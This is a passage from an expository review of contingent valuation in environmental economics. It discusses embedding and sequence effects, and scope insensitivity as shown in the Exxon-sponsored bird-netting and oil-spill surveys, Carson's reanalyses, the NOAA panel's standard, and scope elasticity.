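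To find out whether ordinary goods show embedding too, Randall and Hoehn turned to a model of household demand that Yen and Roe had estimated from spending data in the Dominican Republic. The model covers ten groups of food. Randall and Hoehn calculated what a household spending 224 pesos in total would pay for a cut in the price of rice, or demand as compensation for a rise. They then moved rice down a sequence in which the other food groups underwent similar price changes. The values are in pesos:

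| Change in the price of rice | Measure | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cut | WTP | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 80% cut | WTP | 23.3 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 14.8 |
| 95% cut | WTP | 39.5 | 35.8 | 34.6 | 17.6 |
| 100% rise | WTA | 14.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 |
| 500% rise | WTA | 50.3 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 68.9 |

When other foods are already cheap, households have less reason to fill up on rice, so cheaper rice saves them less. An 80% cut in the price of rice is therefore worth 36% less when it is valued tenth in a sequence of price cuts than when it is valued first. This example shows, without surveys about birds or coral, that a good's position in a sequence can affect its economic value.

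The simulation does less to explain the size of the effect. Randall and Hoehn chose this demand model partly because Yen and Roe had estimated it in a way consistent with economic theory, so the results illustrate the theory and do not test it. Moving rice from first to third place lowers the value of an 80% price cut by only 6%, whereas rescue equipment lost 88% of its mean value over the same two steps. Even in tenth place, after a very large fall in the price of all other food, the rice price cut keeps nearly two-thirds of its value. Carson replies that public goods should show larger effects than goods in shops because people cannot choose how much of them to have. He cites a 1994 analysis by Flores that concludes large sequence effects are likely to be typical under that restriction.

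### Does the interview enlarge the effect?

A critic can give up the premise about irrelevance and claim instead that the interview itself produces the variation. Randall and Hoehn answer that the interview cannot produce all of it, since the values of market goods also vary with position. They think it could produce some, and they describe two ways this might happen.

Respondents may not finish working out what they can afford. To find the most they would pay for a reserve, they would have to reconsider their spending on food, holidays, the car and perhaps the house. In a short interview they may shift money only within what they think of as their environmental spending. Their answer would then be too low even for a good offered alone, and it would fall too quickly as they paid for further goods from the same small budget. Randall and Hoehn simulated this with the same food data, comparing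 households that could rearrange only their food budget with households that could rearrange all their spending. Rearranging all spending raised WTP for an 80% price cut by 27% when food took 40% of spending, and by 161% when food took only 1%. Most households spend very little directly on the environment, so the error could be large.

The other possibility adds what Randall and Hoehn call tunnel vision. A respondent considering a single good overlooks other things the money could buy and offers too much for it. When more goods are listed, the small budget runs out and the offers become too low. Randall and Hoehn are reconstructing what Kahneman and Knetsch must have had in mind, because the original paper contains no model of how people arrive at their answers.

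In both accounts interviews exaggerate embedding, but the accounts differ on the value people state for a good on its own. Incomplete budgeting makes that value too low or at best correct, while tunnel vision makes it too high. Randall and Hoehn thought comparisons with real purchases showed no systematic overstatement, though they called the evidence less than conclusive. The results for Wisconsin deer permits fit tunnel vision somewhat better, since none of those survey values was too low.

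### Which value a decision needs

Kahneman and Knetsch's charge that the values are arbitrary would still hold if nobody could say which position in the sequence was right. Randall and Hoehn argue that the decision being made usually determines the position. An oil spill is damage that has already happened, not one proposal among many, so in their view the survey should value it alone. Valuing it alone also brings WTP as close as possible to WTA, the correct measure for such damage. Carson and his co-authors show that if the goods are substitutes and people want more of them as they grow richer, valuing the good later in the sequence widens the gap between WTP and WTA.

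Budgeting for several programs is more difficult. The package has one total value, but k programs can be ordered in k! ways (720 for six programs), and each program's value depends on the order. Often nothing about the policy favours one order. In *Sequence Effects in the Valuation of Multiple Environmental Programs*, Longo, Hoyos and Markandya accept that theory predicts sequence effects when each program is added to the previous ones, but point out that policy makers dividing a budget may still want values that do not depend on the order of presentation. Neither lake has such a value. The government can instead ask which combination of projects gives the best result for its cost, which requires the values $60 and $90 but no separate figure for the second lake.

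### Criticism of the survey and the reply

The economist V. Kerry Smith criticised Kahneman and Knetsch's article at length in *Arbitrary Values, Good Causes, and Premature Verdicts*, published in the same volume of the journal. According to Carson, Smith and Glenn Harrison both doubted that respondents saw the goods as nested. Group 2 heard a long description of improved disaster preparedness, but Group 1 had little reason to think that "environmental services" included all of it, so the two groups may not have valued a whole and its part. Harrison (1992), in *Valuing public goods with the contingent valuation method*, also criticised Kahneman and Knetsch's idea that people were buying moral satisfaction as empty, because it ruled out no observable behaviour.

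Carson adds that people tend to doubt that a vaguely described, very broad improvement will happen. They can therefore value a narrower good more highly if it seems more likely to be provided, which may be why respondents valued disaster preparedness at $15.69 more than environmental services. When one action produces several goods, respondents can instead expect more than the question describes. If a program buys a habitat to save two endangered species, and three others live there too, respondents may reasonably assume that all five will survive. They will then offer as much for two species as for five because they expect the same outcome.

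In *Contingent valuation and the value of public goods* (1992), a reply to Smith, Kahneman and Knetsch distinguished regular from perfect embedding. Hoevenagel defines both terms in *The validity of the contingent valuation method* (1996). Regular embedding occurs when a good's value is lower if researchers infer it from the value of a more inclusive good than if people value the good on its own. Perfect embedding occurs when people give similar values to a good and to a more inclusive one. Most economists could accept regular embedding, since their theory predicts it. Perfect embedding threatens the method because it suggests that people would pay about the same for whatever the interviewer names.

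The objection about nesting weakens the telephone survey's evidence for both regular and perfect embedding, but it does not apply to rescue equipment, which is plainly part of disaster preparedness. Between Groups 2 and 3, the mean for equipment fell from $122.64 when valued alone to $74.65 when valued after the larger good, a drop of 39%, and the median fell by 36%. This is a large regular embedding effect, but much smaller than the ninefold difference that made the survey famous. The test of perfect embedding compares the two goods when each was valued first. Disaster preparedness had a mean 24% higher than rescue equipment and a median twice as high. Carson considers this "the expected result", while Baron describes the average values of the two goods as about the same. With fewer than 80 people in each group, and means several times the medians, the data do little to settle their disagreement.

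Hoevenagel looked for both effects in six samples of the Dutch population. People valued a package of six goods, and also a package of two, more highly than one of the goods in it, so he did not find perfect embedding. He attributes this to clear descriptions. Regular embedding appeared only among respondents who had valued the package before the single good. Those who had only received information about the package valued the single good the same as those who had heard nothing about the package.

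This agrees with economic theory, because respondents who have been told about the package but have not mentally bought the other five goods still lack them. But it also fits a less flattering explanation, that people who have just named a sum for six goods feel obliged to name a smaller one for a single good. The effect is not universal. *Two valuation questions in one survey* used four versions of a questionnaire, alternating the order of a comprehensive good and one of two subsets of it, and found some evidence of a sequence effect with one subset.

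### What substitution and budgets can explain

Substitution explains why a good is worth less later in a list and why values from separate surveys add up to more than the value of the package. It also has two testable implications. First, the values in a sequence should add up to the same total in any order, and Randall and Hoehn cite a 1991 test by Pei-Ing Wu that supports this. Second, if a survey asks how much compensation people would want for each of a series of losses, the amounts should rise down the list. Respondents who simply give smaller answers as an interview goes on would ask for less compensation later, so such a survey could tell the two explanations apart.

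Income alone explains very little of the drop. If a household earns $40,000 a year and its WTP for rescue equipment rises in proportion to its income, paying $136 for environmental services reduces that income by 0.34% and would lower an offer of $122.64 by about 40 cents. If the household has only $1,000 to spare after its fixed commitments, the offer would fall by about $17. For the offer to drop by more than $100, people would need to have a small mental budget reserved for good causes. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments on embedding and related effects, and their results were generally inconsistent with such budgets.

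Substitution can explain even cases where a part and a whole receive nearly the same value. Morrison (2000), in *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay*, divides WTP into a generic component, which all goods of a kind share, and a component specific to each good. The resident might pay $30 to have any clean lake nearby and another $30 for each particular lake, which gives $60 for one and $90 for both. With a generic component of $55 and specific ones of $5, she would pay $60 for one lake and $65 for both. Her answers would look like perfect embedding, although she had made no mistake. Morrison applied the model to a British survey about car safety features that would protect only the respondent. The answers showed embedding, and isolating the components removed it. Because the safety features were a private good, moral satisfaction from supporting a public cause could not explain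 the embedding.

Some results are too extreme for substitution to explain naturally. Baron reports that Kemp and Maxwell started with a broad range of public goods, narrowed it down in several steps and obtained a value for the final good that was 1/300 of its value in isolation. If substitution caused this, the rest of the package must have provided almost everything that the good itself could. Repeated division is a simpler explanation. A respondent who splits a sum equally among four categories at each of four successive steps assigns 1/256 of it to the final good, whatever that good is.

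A researcher can tell close substitutes from indifference to the size of the package by asking what the second lake is worth once the first is clean. A resident who sees the lakes as close substitutes will answer $5. If she answers $60 after valuing both lakes together at $65, her answers contradict each other. Baron describes a survey with this pattern. Separate samples offered little or no more to protect three American wilderness areas than to protect one, yet people told that one or two areas were already safe offered just as much for the next. Carson objects that the comparisons depend on what respondents assumed about development in the other areas. If respondents accepted the description, neither substitution nor a limited budget can explain their answers, since both imply a lower offer for each additional area.

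## Scope insensitivity: when more of a good is not valued more

Two clean lakes should be worth at least as much as one, and somewhat more to anyone who has any use for the second, though cleaning the second may add little if the lakes are close substitutes. A scope test checks whether answers follow this rule. The researcher describes a smaller and a larger amount of the same good, usually offers each as the only proposal, and compares the sums people state.

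### One respondent or separate samples

In an internal test, the same person values both amounts of the good. In an external test, the researcher asks each of two random samples to value a different amount and compares the average values.

Surveys nearly always pass internal tests, in which the same person values different amounts of a good, but Daniel Kahneman thought this proved little. Someone who has just offered $40 to clean ten lakes and is then asked about fifty can see that the second figure should be higher to be consistent with the first, even if they have no idea what either cleanup is worth. In an external test, each respondent values only one amount, so they have no earlier answer to match.

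Carson replies with a survey that Michael Hanemann designed about Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued three successive rises in the water level, each of which would require the state to buy more water. They valued the second more than the first, but the third much less than either. The third rise would have toppled many of the tufa towers, the limestone columns the lake is famous for, and displaced some species while helping others. Respondents who just added some amount for each step would have offered more for the third rise too.

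The Mono Lake respondents clearly paid attention to the details, but they could compare three water levels. An external test is harder to pass because each person hears about only one level, and their answers must be consistent with those of people who heard about another. Kevin Boyle, in his foreword to the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues, calls this a stricter standard than shoppers have to meet, since shoppers see the alternatives side by side. He mentions work by Foster and Mourato in which a choice experiment, which also lets people compare, showed more sensitivity to scope than a parallel contingent valuation survey.

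That is a fair defence of the respondents, but it does not make the estimate valid. In a damage assessment, people usually hear about one spill and name or accept one sum. If they would have given the same answer for a spill ten times as large, the sum does not measure the damage from this one. The NOAA panel's requirement that answers vary with scope is therefore generally understood to call for independent samples.

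External tests also need many more respondents. If answers have a standard deviation of s and each of two samples has n people, the standard error of the difference between the means is s√(2/n). If the same n people value both amounts, and their two answers have a correlation of r, it is s√(2(1 − r)/n). With a correlation of 0.8, an internal test with 100 people is as precise as an external test with 500 in each sample. A failed external test can therefore mean that people ignored the amount, or only that the samples were too small.

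### The lakes of Ontario

At a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop in 1984, Kahneman first compared what people would pay for all of Ontario's lakes with what they would pay for those of one small area, Muskoka. A written version followed in 1986. He presented a graph from a short telephone survey and argued that Toronto residents would pay little more for the whole province's lakes than for Muskoka's. He concluded that they were expressing an ideology rather than an economic value.

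Kahneman and Knetsch repeated the example in 1992, describing the value for the whole province as "only slightly higher". Writers on cost-benefit analysis and decision making then cited the example as established fact. Carson estimated the two values from the original graph and found that the value for all the lakes was about 50% higher.

Neither publication included a statistical test, so neither the 50% gap read off a graph nor the word "slightly" can prove whether people responded to the number of lakes. Whether a 50% gap is small is a separate question, which depends on how much more a province full of lakes should be worth than one district. The example was too weak to support the arguments that critics and textbooks based on it, and settling the dispute required an experiment with random samples and published figures.

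### Netting over the oil ponds

The idea for that experiment came from a newspaper. Richard Dunford, a member of the team Exxon had hired, read that more birds died by landing in ponds of waste oil in the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than in the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The ponds offered a simple example that was less emotional than the spill. William Desvousges later recalled expecting the survey to pass.

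Desvousges and colleagues recruited shoppers at two malls, one in suburban Atlanta and one in Gainesville, Georgia, in May and June 1991. They chose the area because it lies outside the flyway, so few shoppers there would have hunted or watched these birds. Participants had to be over 19 and could not be full-time students, and nearly half were in their twenties. They filled in a booklet on their own, which took 10 to 12 minutes on average, and were not paid.

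The booklet explained what migratory waterfowl are, showed a map of the flyways and described the ponds. A proposed federal regulation would require owners to cover the ponds with heavy wire netting. Oil companies would pass on the cost, which would raise the price of petroleum products and of most other things. After a reminder about income, expenses and other uses for the money, respondents answered an open-ended question about the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices.

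Researchers randomly assigned each shopper one of three versions of the questionnaire, in which the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Every version also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway. Shoppers completed 398, 408 and 399 questionnaires for the three versions respectively, or 1,205 in total.

About 70% of the answers were usable. Roughly one respondent in six gave no figure, and another 8% wrote zero but gave a reason that the team classed as a protest. The team also removed 3% as statistical outliers and 1% who had offered more than a quarter of their income or at least $10,000. The remaining 855 answers produced these results:

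| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population in the booklet | much less than 1% | less than 1% | about 2% |
| Share by arithmetic | 0.02% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Usable answers | 288 | 286 | 281 |
| Mean | $80 (62 to 98) | $78 (65 to 91) | $88 (72 to 104) |
| Median | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Mean from the linear model | $59 (41 to 77) | $59 (47 to 71) | $71 (55 to 87) |
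| Mean from the logarithmic model | $81 (55 to 107) | $80 (54 to 106) | $123 (75 to 171) |

The ranges are approximate 90% confidence intervals, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The monograph gives no intervals for the medians. The identical medians are slightly less striking than they look, because people who have to name a sum tend to choose a round one. When many answers are exactly $25, the median can stay there even if the answers above and below it change.

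Desvousges and colleagues first compared the whole distributions without assuming any particular shape. The Wilcoxon rank sum test, which ranks the answers from two samples together and checks whether one sample tends to rank higher, gave p-values between 0.145 and 0.457 for the three pairs. A permutation test, which compares the amounts themselves and is more sensitive to extreme answers, gave p-values between 0.185 and 0.425. All were well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

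They then fitted tobit models, a type of regression for data in which many answers are zero. The models adjusted for age, whether the respondent had hunted waterfowl or read about them, and whether they regarded any death of waterfowl as a serious problem. The linear model allows a person's underlying value to fall below zero, which explains its lower means. It showed no significant difference in value between any two of the three numbers of birds. In the logarithmic model, 200,000 birds were valued more than either smaller number, but the differences were significant only at the 10% level, and this model fitted the data less well.

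A likelihood-ratio test, however, firmly rejected the hypothesis that the same regression equation describes all three samples. In the linear model, having hunted waterfowl added $112 to a person's stated value in the 2,000-bird version, $42 in the next and $67 in the last. So the relationship between people's backgrounds and their answers differed across the samples, even though the average answers were similar. This difference is hard to interpret because backgrounds explained at most 14% of the variation in answers.

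### How much the bird experiment proves

A failed scope test is informative only if the experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting a difference. The means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds have standard errors of about $11.0 and $9.9, so their difference has a standard error of √(11.0² + 9.9²), or about $14.8. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the mean for 200,000 birds had to exceed the mean for 2,000 by about $24 to be significant. For the test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference had to be about $37, or 46% of the value of saving 2,000 birds. The experiment could easily have missed a 25% increase, but it would almost certainly have detected a doubling. Because the number of birds increased a hundredfold, the result is strong evidence that these shoppers responded weakly to the number, though not that they ignored it completely.

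One possible explanation is that respondents remembered only the percentages of the bird population. Desvousges and colleagues included these because people in earlier focus groups had often worked out percentages for themselves. But "much less than 1%" and "less than 1%" sound almost the same, and "about 2%" is still a small share, so a respondent who remembered only the percentages would barely have noticed the hundredfold increase in birds.

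Carson draws attention to these labels and reanalyses the team's data using the percentages. After the team had trimmed the most extreme 10% of answers, he regressed the stated sums on the percentage of birds saved. Each extra percentage point added about $8.50 to a base of $47 (p = 0.001), so going from almost nothing to 2% raises the predicted value by about a third. However, the trimmed values still did not rise at every step. The two smaller numbers of birds are almost the same when expressed as percentages, so the regression mainly compares 200,000 birds with the other two versions combined. Carson concedes that anyone who accepts evidence from a quick survey in a shopping mall should probably count this one in favour of insensitivity.

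The percentages may explain why the sums were so close, but not why they were so high. Losing 2,000 birds out of 8.5 million makes no difference to the survival of the population, so a respondent who cared only about survival should have offered close to nothing, but the average offer was $80.

Another explanation is that all three booklets proposed the same netting over the same type of pond. In the pretests, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people were estimating what a program would cost, not what it was worth to them, so they added a sentence in bold type to discourage this. They also added that the ponds were in remote areas, because some people in the pretests worried that children might fall in. A shopper who was still thinking about the cost of netting or the danger of the ponds had no reason to name a different sum when the number of birds changed.

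Schkade and Payne had respondents think aloud while answering the same questionnaire. With only 28 to 30 people per version, the mean sums were $84, $62 and $122, and the medians were $25, $30 and $50. Their tests found no significant difference. Carson points out that these tests ignored the order of the three numbers of birds, which wastes information because the sums should in theory rise with the number. When he regressed the logarithm of the sums on the number of birds, he found a significant slope (t = 1.80, one-sided). The fitted sum roughly doubles, from about $22 for 2,000 birds to $43 for 200,000. Without the two largest answers, the means are $54, $62 and $88, which also rise with the number of birds.

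People who answered slowly, with an interviewer in the room, may therefore have paid more attention to the number than shoppers did. But the evidence comes from fewer than 90 people and an analysis that Carson chose after seeing the data. His regression would be more convincing if someone had specified it in advance and repeated the interviews with several hundred people.

### Small spills and all spills

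The companion experiment on oil spills attracted little notice, although it used both question formats and a topic that respondents already knew from the news. Desvousges and colleagues described rapid-response centres for oil spills. In one version, local centres at every American port that handles oil would prevent 90% of the environmental damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons, but would do nothing about larger ones. The other version added regional centres that would prevent 75% of the damage from larger spills.

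In the open-ended format, 406 shoppers considered the smaller program and 411 the larger one. After the same kind of cleaning as in the bird experiment, the mean was $144 for small spills and $95 for all spills, with a median of $50 for both. The tobit models gave $129 and $81, or $198 and $102 in the logarithmic version. On average, people offered about a third less for the larger program, and in most of the tests the gap was too large to be plausibly due to sampling error.

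The referendum format used another 790 shoppers, with yearly costs between $10 and $1,000:

| Yearly cost | Yes, small spills | Yes, all spills |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 69% | 67% |
| $25 | 57% | 66% |
| $50 | 52% | 57% |
| $100 | 56% | 49% |
| $250 | 33% | 36% |
| $1,000 | 30% | 38% |

In the referendum, the larger program had slightly more support overall (52% of respondents against 50%), but a test of the whole pattern found no significant difference. The estimated means in the linear model were $240 and $354, a gap of nearly 50%, but their standard errors were $85 and $126. Desvousges and colleagues calculated that a gap of that size would be significant only with samples about three times as large. The referendum result is therefore much weaker evidence of insensitivity than the open-ended one. Oddly, about a third of these shoppers agreed to pay $1,000 a year whichever program they saw.

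Carson objects that the larger program came with a lower rate of success. It prevented 90% of the damage from small spills as well as 75% of the damage from large ones, but a hasty reader might notice only that one program was 90% effective and the other 75%, and offer less for the larger program. This could explain why the larger program received lower offers, which disregard for size alone cannot explain.

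The questionnaire's wording may also help to explain the failure. An early draft called the spills "small", but the team removed the word because people in the pretests felt it made the spills sound unimportant. The final version gave the limit of 50,000 gallons and stated that the local centres would not be effective against larger spills. Respondents could therefore tell that the program was limited, but they did not see the broader program that the other sample was valuing, and they may have had little idea how much the limit left out. Someone who does not know that the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 220 times as much may think 50,000 gallons is enormous. This also shows how hard it is to value an unfamiliar quantity with nothing to compare it to.

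### Three wilderness areas

Peter Diamond and colleagues, also sponsored by Exxon, asked separate samples in the Rocky Mountain states about wilderness areas that might be opened to development. They compared the sums respondents said they would pay to protect Washakie (0.7 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) and Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million). A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks for any difference among groups but ignores their order, gave a p-value of 0.42. Diamond and colleagues concluded that respondents were insensitive to scope.

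Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the data with a regression on acreage, which does use the order of the acreages. Carson reports that the sum people offered rose by about $59 for each extra million acres (t = 2.19). Carson and Flores then dropped the constant because it did not differ significantly from zero, and t rose to 6.60. The higher figure is not good evidence of sensitivity to scope, because a line forced through zero will slope upwards whenever people offer positive sums for positive acreages, whether or not they care about size.

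Neither analysis is a clean test of scope, because the three areas are different places. An area of 0.7 million acres may have better scenery or more wildlife than one of 1.3 million. Theory predicts a higher value for the larger good only when it contains the smaller one.

In the same survey, one sample valued Selway-Bitterroot alone, and another valued all 57 wilderness areas in the region, which together have about ten times as much land. The mean value was $28.54 for Selway-Bitterroot and $78.90 for all 57, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The survey therefore shows a clear, though less than threefold, response to scope, even though critics often cite it as evidence of insensitivity.

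### More than thirty tests with a scope response

In 1994 Diamond and Hausman wrote that they knew of no comparable tests by supporters of contingent valuation. Carson searched the literature for surveys in which separate samples had valued different amounts of a good. Many of the researchers were comparing versions of a project rather than setting out to test scope, and used separate samples so that one version would not influence answers about another.

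His list contains 31 studies since Kahneman's talk that found a significant effect (p < 0.10). The goods include Norwegian pollution control, wetlands in Kentucky, waiting times in the British National Health Service and the number of deaths avoided in car accidents. In 19 of the studies, people were thought to value the good largely for reasons other than using it. This counts against the suggestion by Desvousges and colleagues that scope insensitivity is specific to nonuse values.

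Carson gives most weight to two large surveys with in-person interviews and extensive visual aids. One compared two scenarios of damage from mining in Australia's Kakadu Conservation Zone, and the other compared two plans to speed up the recovery of injured natural resources. In both, the difference in valuations was statistically significant (p < 0.001). He also cites surveys on spotted owls and on debris washed up on distant beaches, where respondents reacted to quite subtle differences between versions.

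His indirect evidence is broader but less relevant. Estimates run from under $1 for ten days of better winter visibility at the Grand Canyon to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment, so people do not offer the same sum for everything. But a person can know that an arthritis treatment is worth more than a clear view without knowing whether saving 20,000 birds is worth more than saving 2,000. Carson and others also compared 616 pairs of estimates. In each pair, both estimates were for roughly the same good, one from a survey and the other from what people actually did, such as how far they travelled to a lake. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on how they treated the data, but such comparisons are only possible for goods that people use.

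The direct tests show that contingent valuation surveys are not always insensitive to scope. Many surveys may still be, and in some of the listed studies stated values did not rise further for the largest program. Richard Ready found that people valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them. He suggested that respondents did not believe anyone could save every farm.

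### How often surveys pass

Carson's list cannot give a pass rate, because he selected the studies for having found an effect. He says that only "a handful" of studies failed to reject insensitivity. If that means five, which is a guess, then 31 of 36 passed, or 86%. But two of the 31, the studies by Diamond and colleagues and by Schkade and Payne, pass only in Carson's reanalysis. At least five others include a comparison that failed. In one, people responded to scope with a payment card but not in a referendum question, while in another they responded in a bidding game but not with a payment card. If only studies without such problems count as passes, then on the same guess at most 24 of the 36 passed, or 67%.

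Journals may also prefer significant results, and a study with several comparisons has several chances of finding one. If the amount of the good had no effect, a study with three independent comparisons would still have a 27% chance of at least one p-value below 0.10. Individual results near the threshold are therefore unconvincing. Selective publication can inflate the pass rate, but it cannot explain the whole list. With one comparison per study, researchers would have to run about 310 studies to get 31 false positives, and leave about 280 failures unpublished. A p-value below 0.001 would take about a thousand attempts to get by chance.

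The quality of the surveys is harder to judge fairly, because researchers tend to look for flaws after a survey fails a scope test and seldom look as closely at surveys that pass. Carson attributes most failures to small samples, poor design, changes in how likely the program seemed to succeed, or interviews by telephone and in shopping malls, any of which could hide a real response to scope. The bird survey was quick, but its samples were not unusually small, and the team had tested drafts on 199 people over three months.

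Redesigning a survey can change whether it passes a scope test. In a pilot study by Krieger on information about toxic chemicals in fish, people valued a complete program no differently from a partial one. A difference appeared after Krieger rewrote the questionnaire to make it easier to understand, perhaps because people could see for the first time what they were being offered. But if researchers revise a questionnaire until it passes and report only the final version, the published pass rate depends on how long they kept revising as well as on how much attention respondents paid. The NOAA panel gave researchers more reason to do this in 1993, when it made an adequate response to scope a condition for using a survey in court.

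Both sides had money at stake. Carson had worked on the survey for Alaska, and he or his collaborator Robert Mitchell wrote or co-wrote six of the 31 studies on his list. On Exxon's side, Boyle denies in his foreword to the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues that the company chose the topics. Desvousges gives a somewhat different account in his preface. He recalls that the bird proposal responded to a list of research ideas from Exxon, and he thanks people who worked with the team for guidance "on all aspects of the research".

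A sponsor cannot easily bias a comparison between randomly assigned booklets after respondents have answered, and anyone can check the published figures. The sponsor has more influence over which tests researchers run, how much they spend on interviews and which results they publish. The bird experiment is therefore sound evidence about those shoppers and that booklet, but neither it nor Carson's list is a random sample of surveys.

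In 2010, Boyle still considered it difficult to establish whether stated values respond to scope, and he cited articles from 2004 and 2005 as evidence. Knut Veisten, who led the 2004 article, had also led a 1993 study of Norwegian forests that Carson lists among the passes. The title of the 2005 article begins with "Scope Insensitivity".

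## How much more should a larger good be worth?

A survey can pass a scope test and still produce values that hardly depend on the amount of the good. In the bird experiment, mean WTP was $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. With about 3,700 usable answers per version instead of roughly 285, the same $8 difference would have been statistically significant, and the survey would have passed even though respondents cared no more about the number of birds. To judge whether WTP rises enough with the amount of the good, researchers need some idea of how much it should rise.

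### What determines the size

A scope test assumes only that more of a good is never worse. To predict how much more people will pay, economists must also know how quickly the value of each additional unit declines, what substitutes people have and how much money they can spare.

Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, asked Canadians about new wilderness parks in the far north. Of the country's 39 ecological regions, 29 already had a national park. Respondents received one of several versions of a mail survey, which described parks for one, two, four or all ten of the remaining regions, financed by a one-time surtax. Only 3% of those who voted for the parks thought they might ever visit one. Estimated WTP was $114.66 for one park, $147.17 for two, $211.33 for four and $212.45 for ten. The second park added about $33, the next two about $32 each,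 and the last six about 19 cents each.

Comparing one park with four would have shown a clear response to scope, but comparing four with ten would have shown none. Rollins and Lyke think much of the disagreement about scope arises because surveys test different parts of the same curve. Their explanation requires people to be almost satisfied with four parks. That is possible, but a fall from $32 to 19 cents is sudden, and the last parks should have some value for completing the set, since the plan's stated aim was to represent every region. Respondents may instead have had in mind a maximum they would pay for northern parks in general and reached it at four.

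Diminishing value is a much weaker explanation for the bird experiment. Suppose the value a person places on the bird population is proportional to ln N, where N is the total number of birds, so each additional bird matters a little less. If netting the ponds adds birds to a population of 8.5 million, saving 200,000 is worth 99 times as much as saving 2,000. If the netting keeps the population from falling below 8.5 million, saving 200,000 is worth 101 times as much, because each further death takes a bird from a smaller population. Rollins and Lyke mention a test proposed by the economist Peter Diamond in which WTP should rise more than in proportion to the amount. Their own survey avoided this complication because every version started from the same 29 regions.

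A household that would pay $80 a year for 2,000 birds could rarely afford $8,000 for 200,000, so its budget is a good reason to offer less than a hundred times as much, but not to offer only $88. Substitutes do not explain such a small increase much better. If the millions of other waterfowl make the last 198,000 birds nearly worthless, they should make the first 2,000 nearly worthless too.

### What the NOAA panel asked for

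The NOAA panel listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the "maladies" that would make a survey's findings unreliable, but it gave no figure for an adequate response. Arrow and colleagues reasoned that people who have not had their fill of a good should usually pay "somewhat more for more". The value of additional amounts may decline, but they thought it usually unreasonable to assume that it declines "very abruptly". They expected some decline in the bird experiment, but found a decline to zero after a substantial offer for the first 2,000 birds hard to reconcile with rational choice.

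They also rejected internal tests, which they thought would force the answers apart without making them any more realistic.

An "inadequate" response to scope could be one that is statistically insignificant or one that is implausibly small. In a 1994 passage quoted in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021), the panel's members said they had meant the second, and that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate". They wrote that a survey fails if its estimates are "implausibly unresponsive to the scope of the insult", which they called "a judgment call" that depends on the context. A statistically significant response is therefore not sufficient, and researchers and courts still have to decide what is plausible.

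### Scope elasticity

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, proposed judging the size of a response by its scope elasticity, a measure that Amiran and Hagen had introduced in 2010. It is roughly the percentage by which WTP rises when the amount of the good rises by 1%. For two amounts Q₁ and Q₂, it can be calculated as

E = ln(WTP₂/WTP₁) / ln(Q₂/Q₁)

With an elasticity of 1, doubling the amount doubles the stated value. With an elasticity of 0.5, the amount must quadruple to double the value, and with an elasticity of 0 the amount makes no difference. In the bird experiment, ln(88/80) is 0.095 and ln(100) is 4.605, so the elasticity is about 0.02. The same formula gives these results for other surveys:

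| Comparison | Increase in amount | Stated value | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shoppers in Georgia | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, respondents thinking aloud (Carson's fitted line) | 100 times | $22 to $43 | 0.15 |
| Rocky Mountain wilderness, one area and all 57 | about 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 |
| Northern parks, one and two | 2 times | $114.66 to $147.17 | 0.36 |
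| Northern parks, two and four | 2 times | $147.17 to $211.33 | 0.52 |
| Northern parks, four and ten | 2.5 times | $211.33 to $212.45 | 0.01 |

The elasticity for the shoppers has an approximate 90% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08, so any response was very weak.

A low elasticity can come from respondents who already have nearly enough of the good or from inattentive ones, and the figure alone does not show which. The elasticity between four and ten parks is even lower than the one for birds, and Rollins and Lyke attribute it to people who had nearly all the parks they wanted. The elasticity also does not show whether the values themselves are accurate, since $80 and $88 could both be far too high.

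The result also depends on how the researcher measures the good. For shoppers who noticed only the booklet's loosely worded percentages, nobody can calculate the size of the increase. Dugstad and colleagues use a different formula, which divides each change by the average of its two endpoints. It gives similar answers for small changes, but 0.05 for the birds.

Some differences in scope can't be expressed as a single number. Mullarkey and Bishop (1999), in *Sensitivity to Scope*, asked Wisconsin residents what they would pay to route a highway around 110 acres of wetlands. One group learned that the state would create new wetlands, which scientists expected to perform some of the old ones' functions, such as slowing floods and sheltering wildlife. The other group did not learn about the replacements and so had more to lose. Counting only votes that respondents were definite about, mean WTP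 was $13.68 in the first group and $20.77 in the second, a significant difference with about 120 people in each. The second group's WTP was 52% higher, but we can't calculate an elasticity because flood control and bird habitat have no common unit in which to measure the difference in scope.

### How small is too small

Under the usual assumptions of consumer theory, the elasticity lies between 0 and 1. If each unit is worth something but less than the one before, twice the amount is worth more than the original amount but less than double. Dugstad and colleagues cite a proof by Amiran and Hagen that it can be arbitrarily close to zero without any irrationality. (For damage that gets worse the further it goes, it can also exceed 1.)

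Whitehead therefore asks whether an elasticity is believable in its context instead of setting a minimum. To estimate the likely range, he simulated values from two simple equations. When WTP rose in a straight line with the amount of the good, 95% of the elasticities lay between 0.630 and 0.998. When the relationship could curve, the range was 0.177 to 0.971. He then calculated elasticities for several published surveys, including some that critics had disputed, and all fell within the simulated range.

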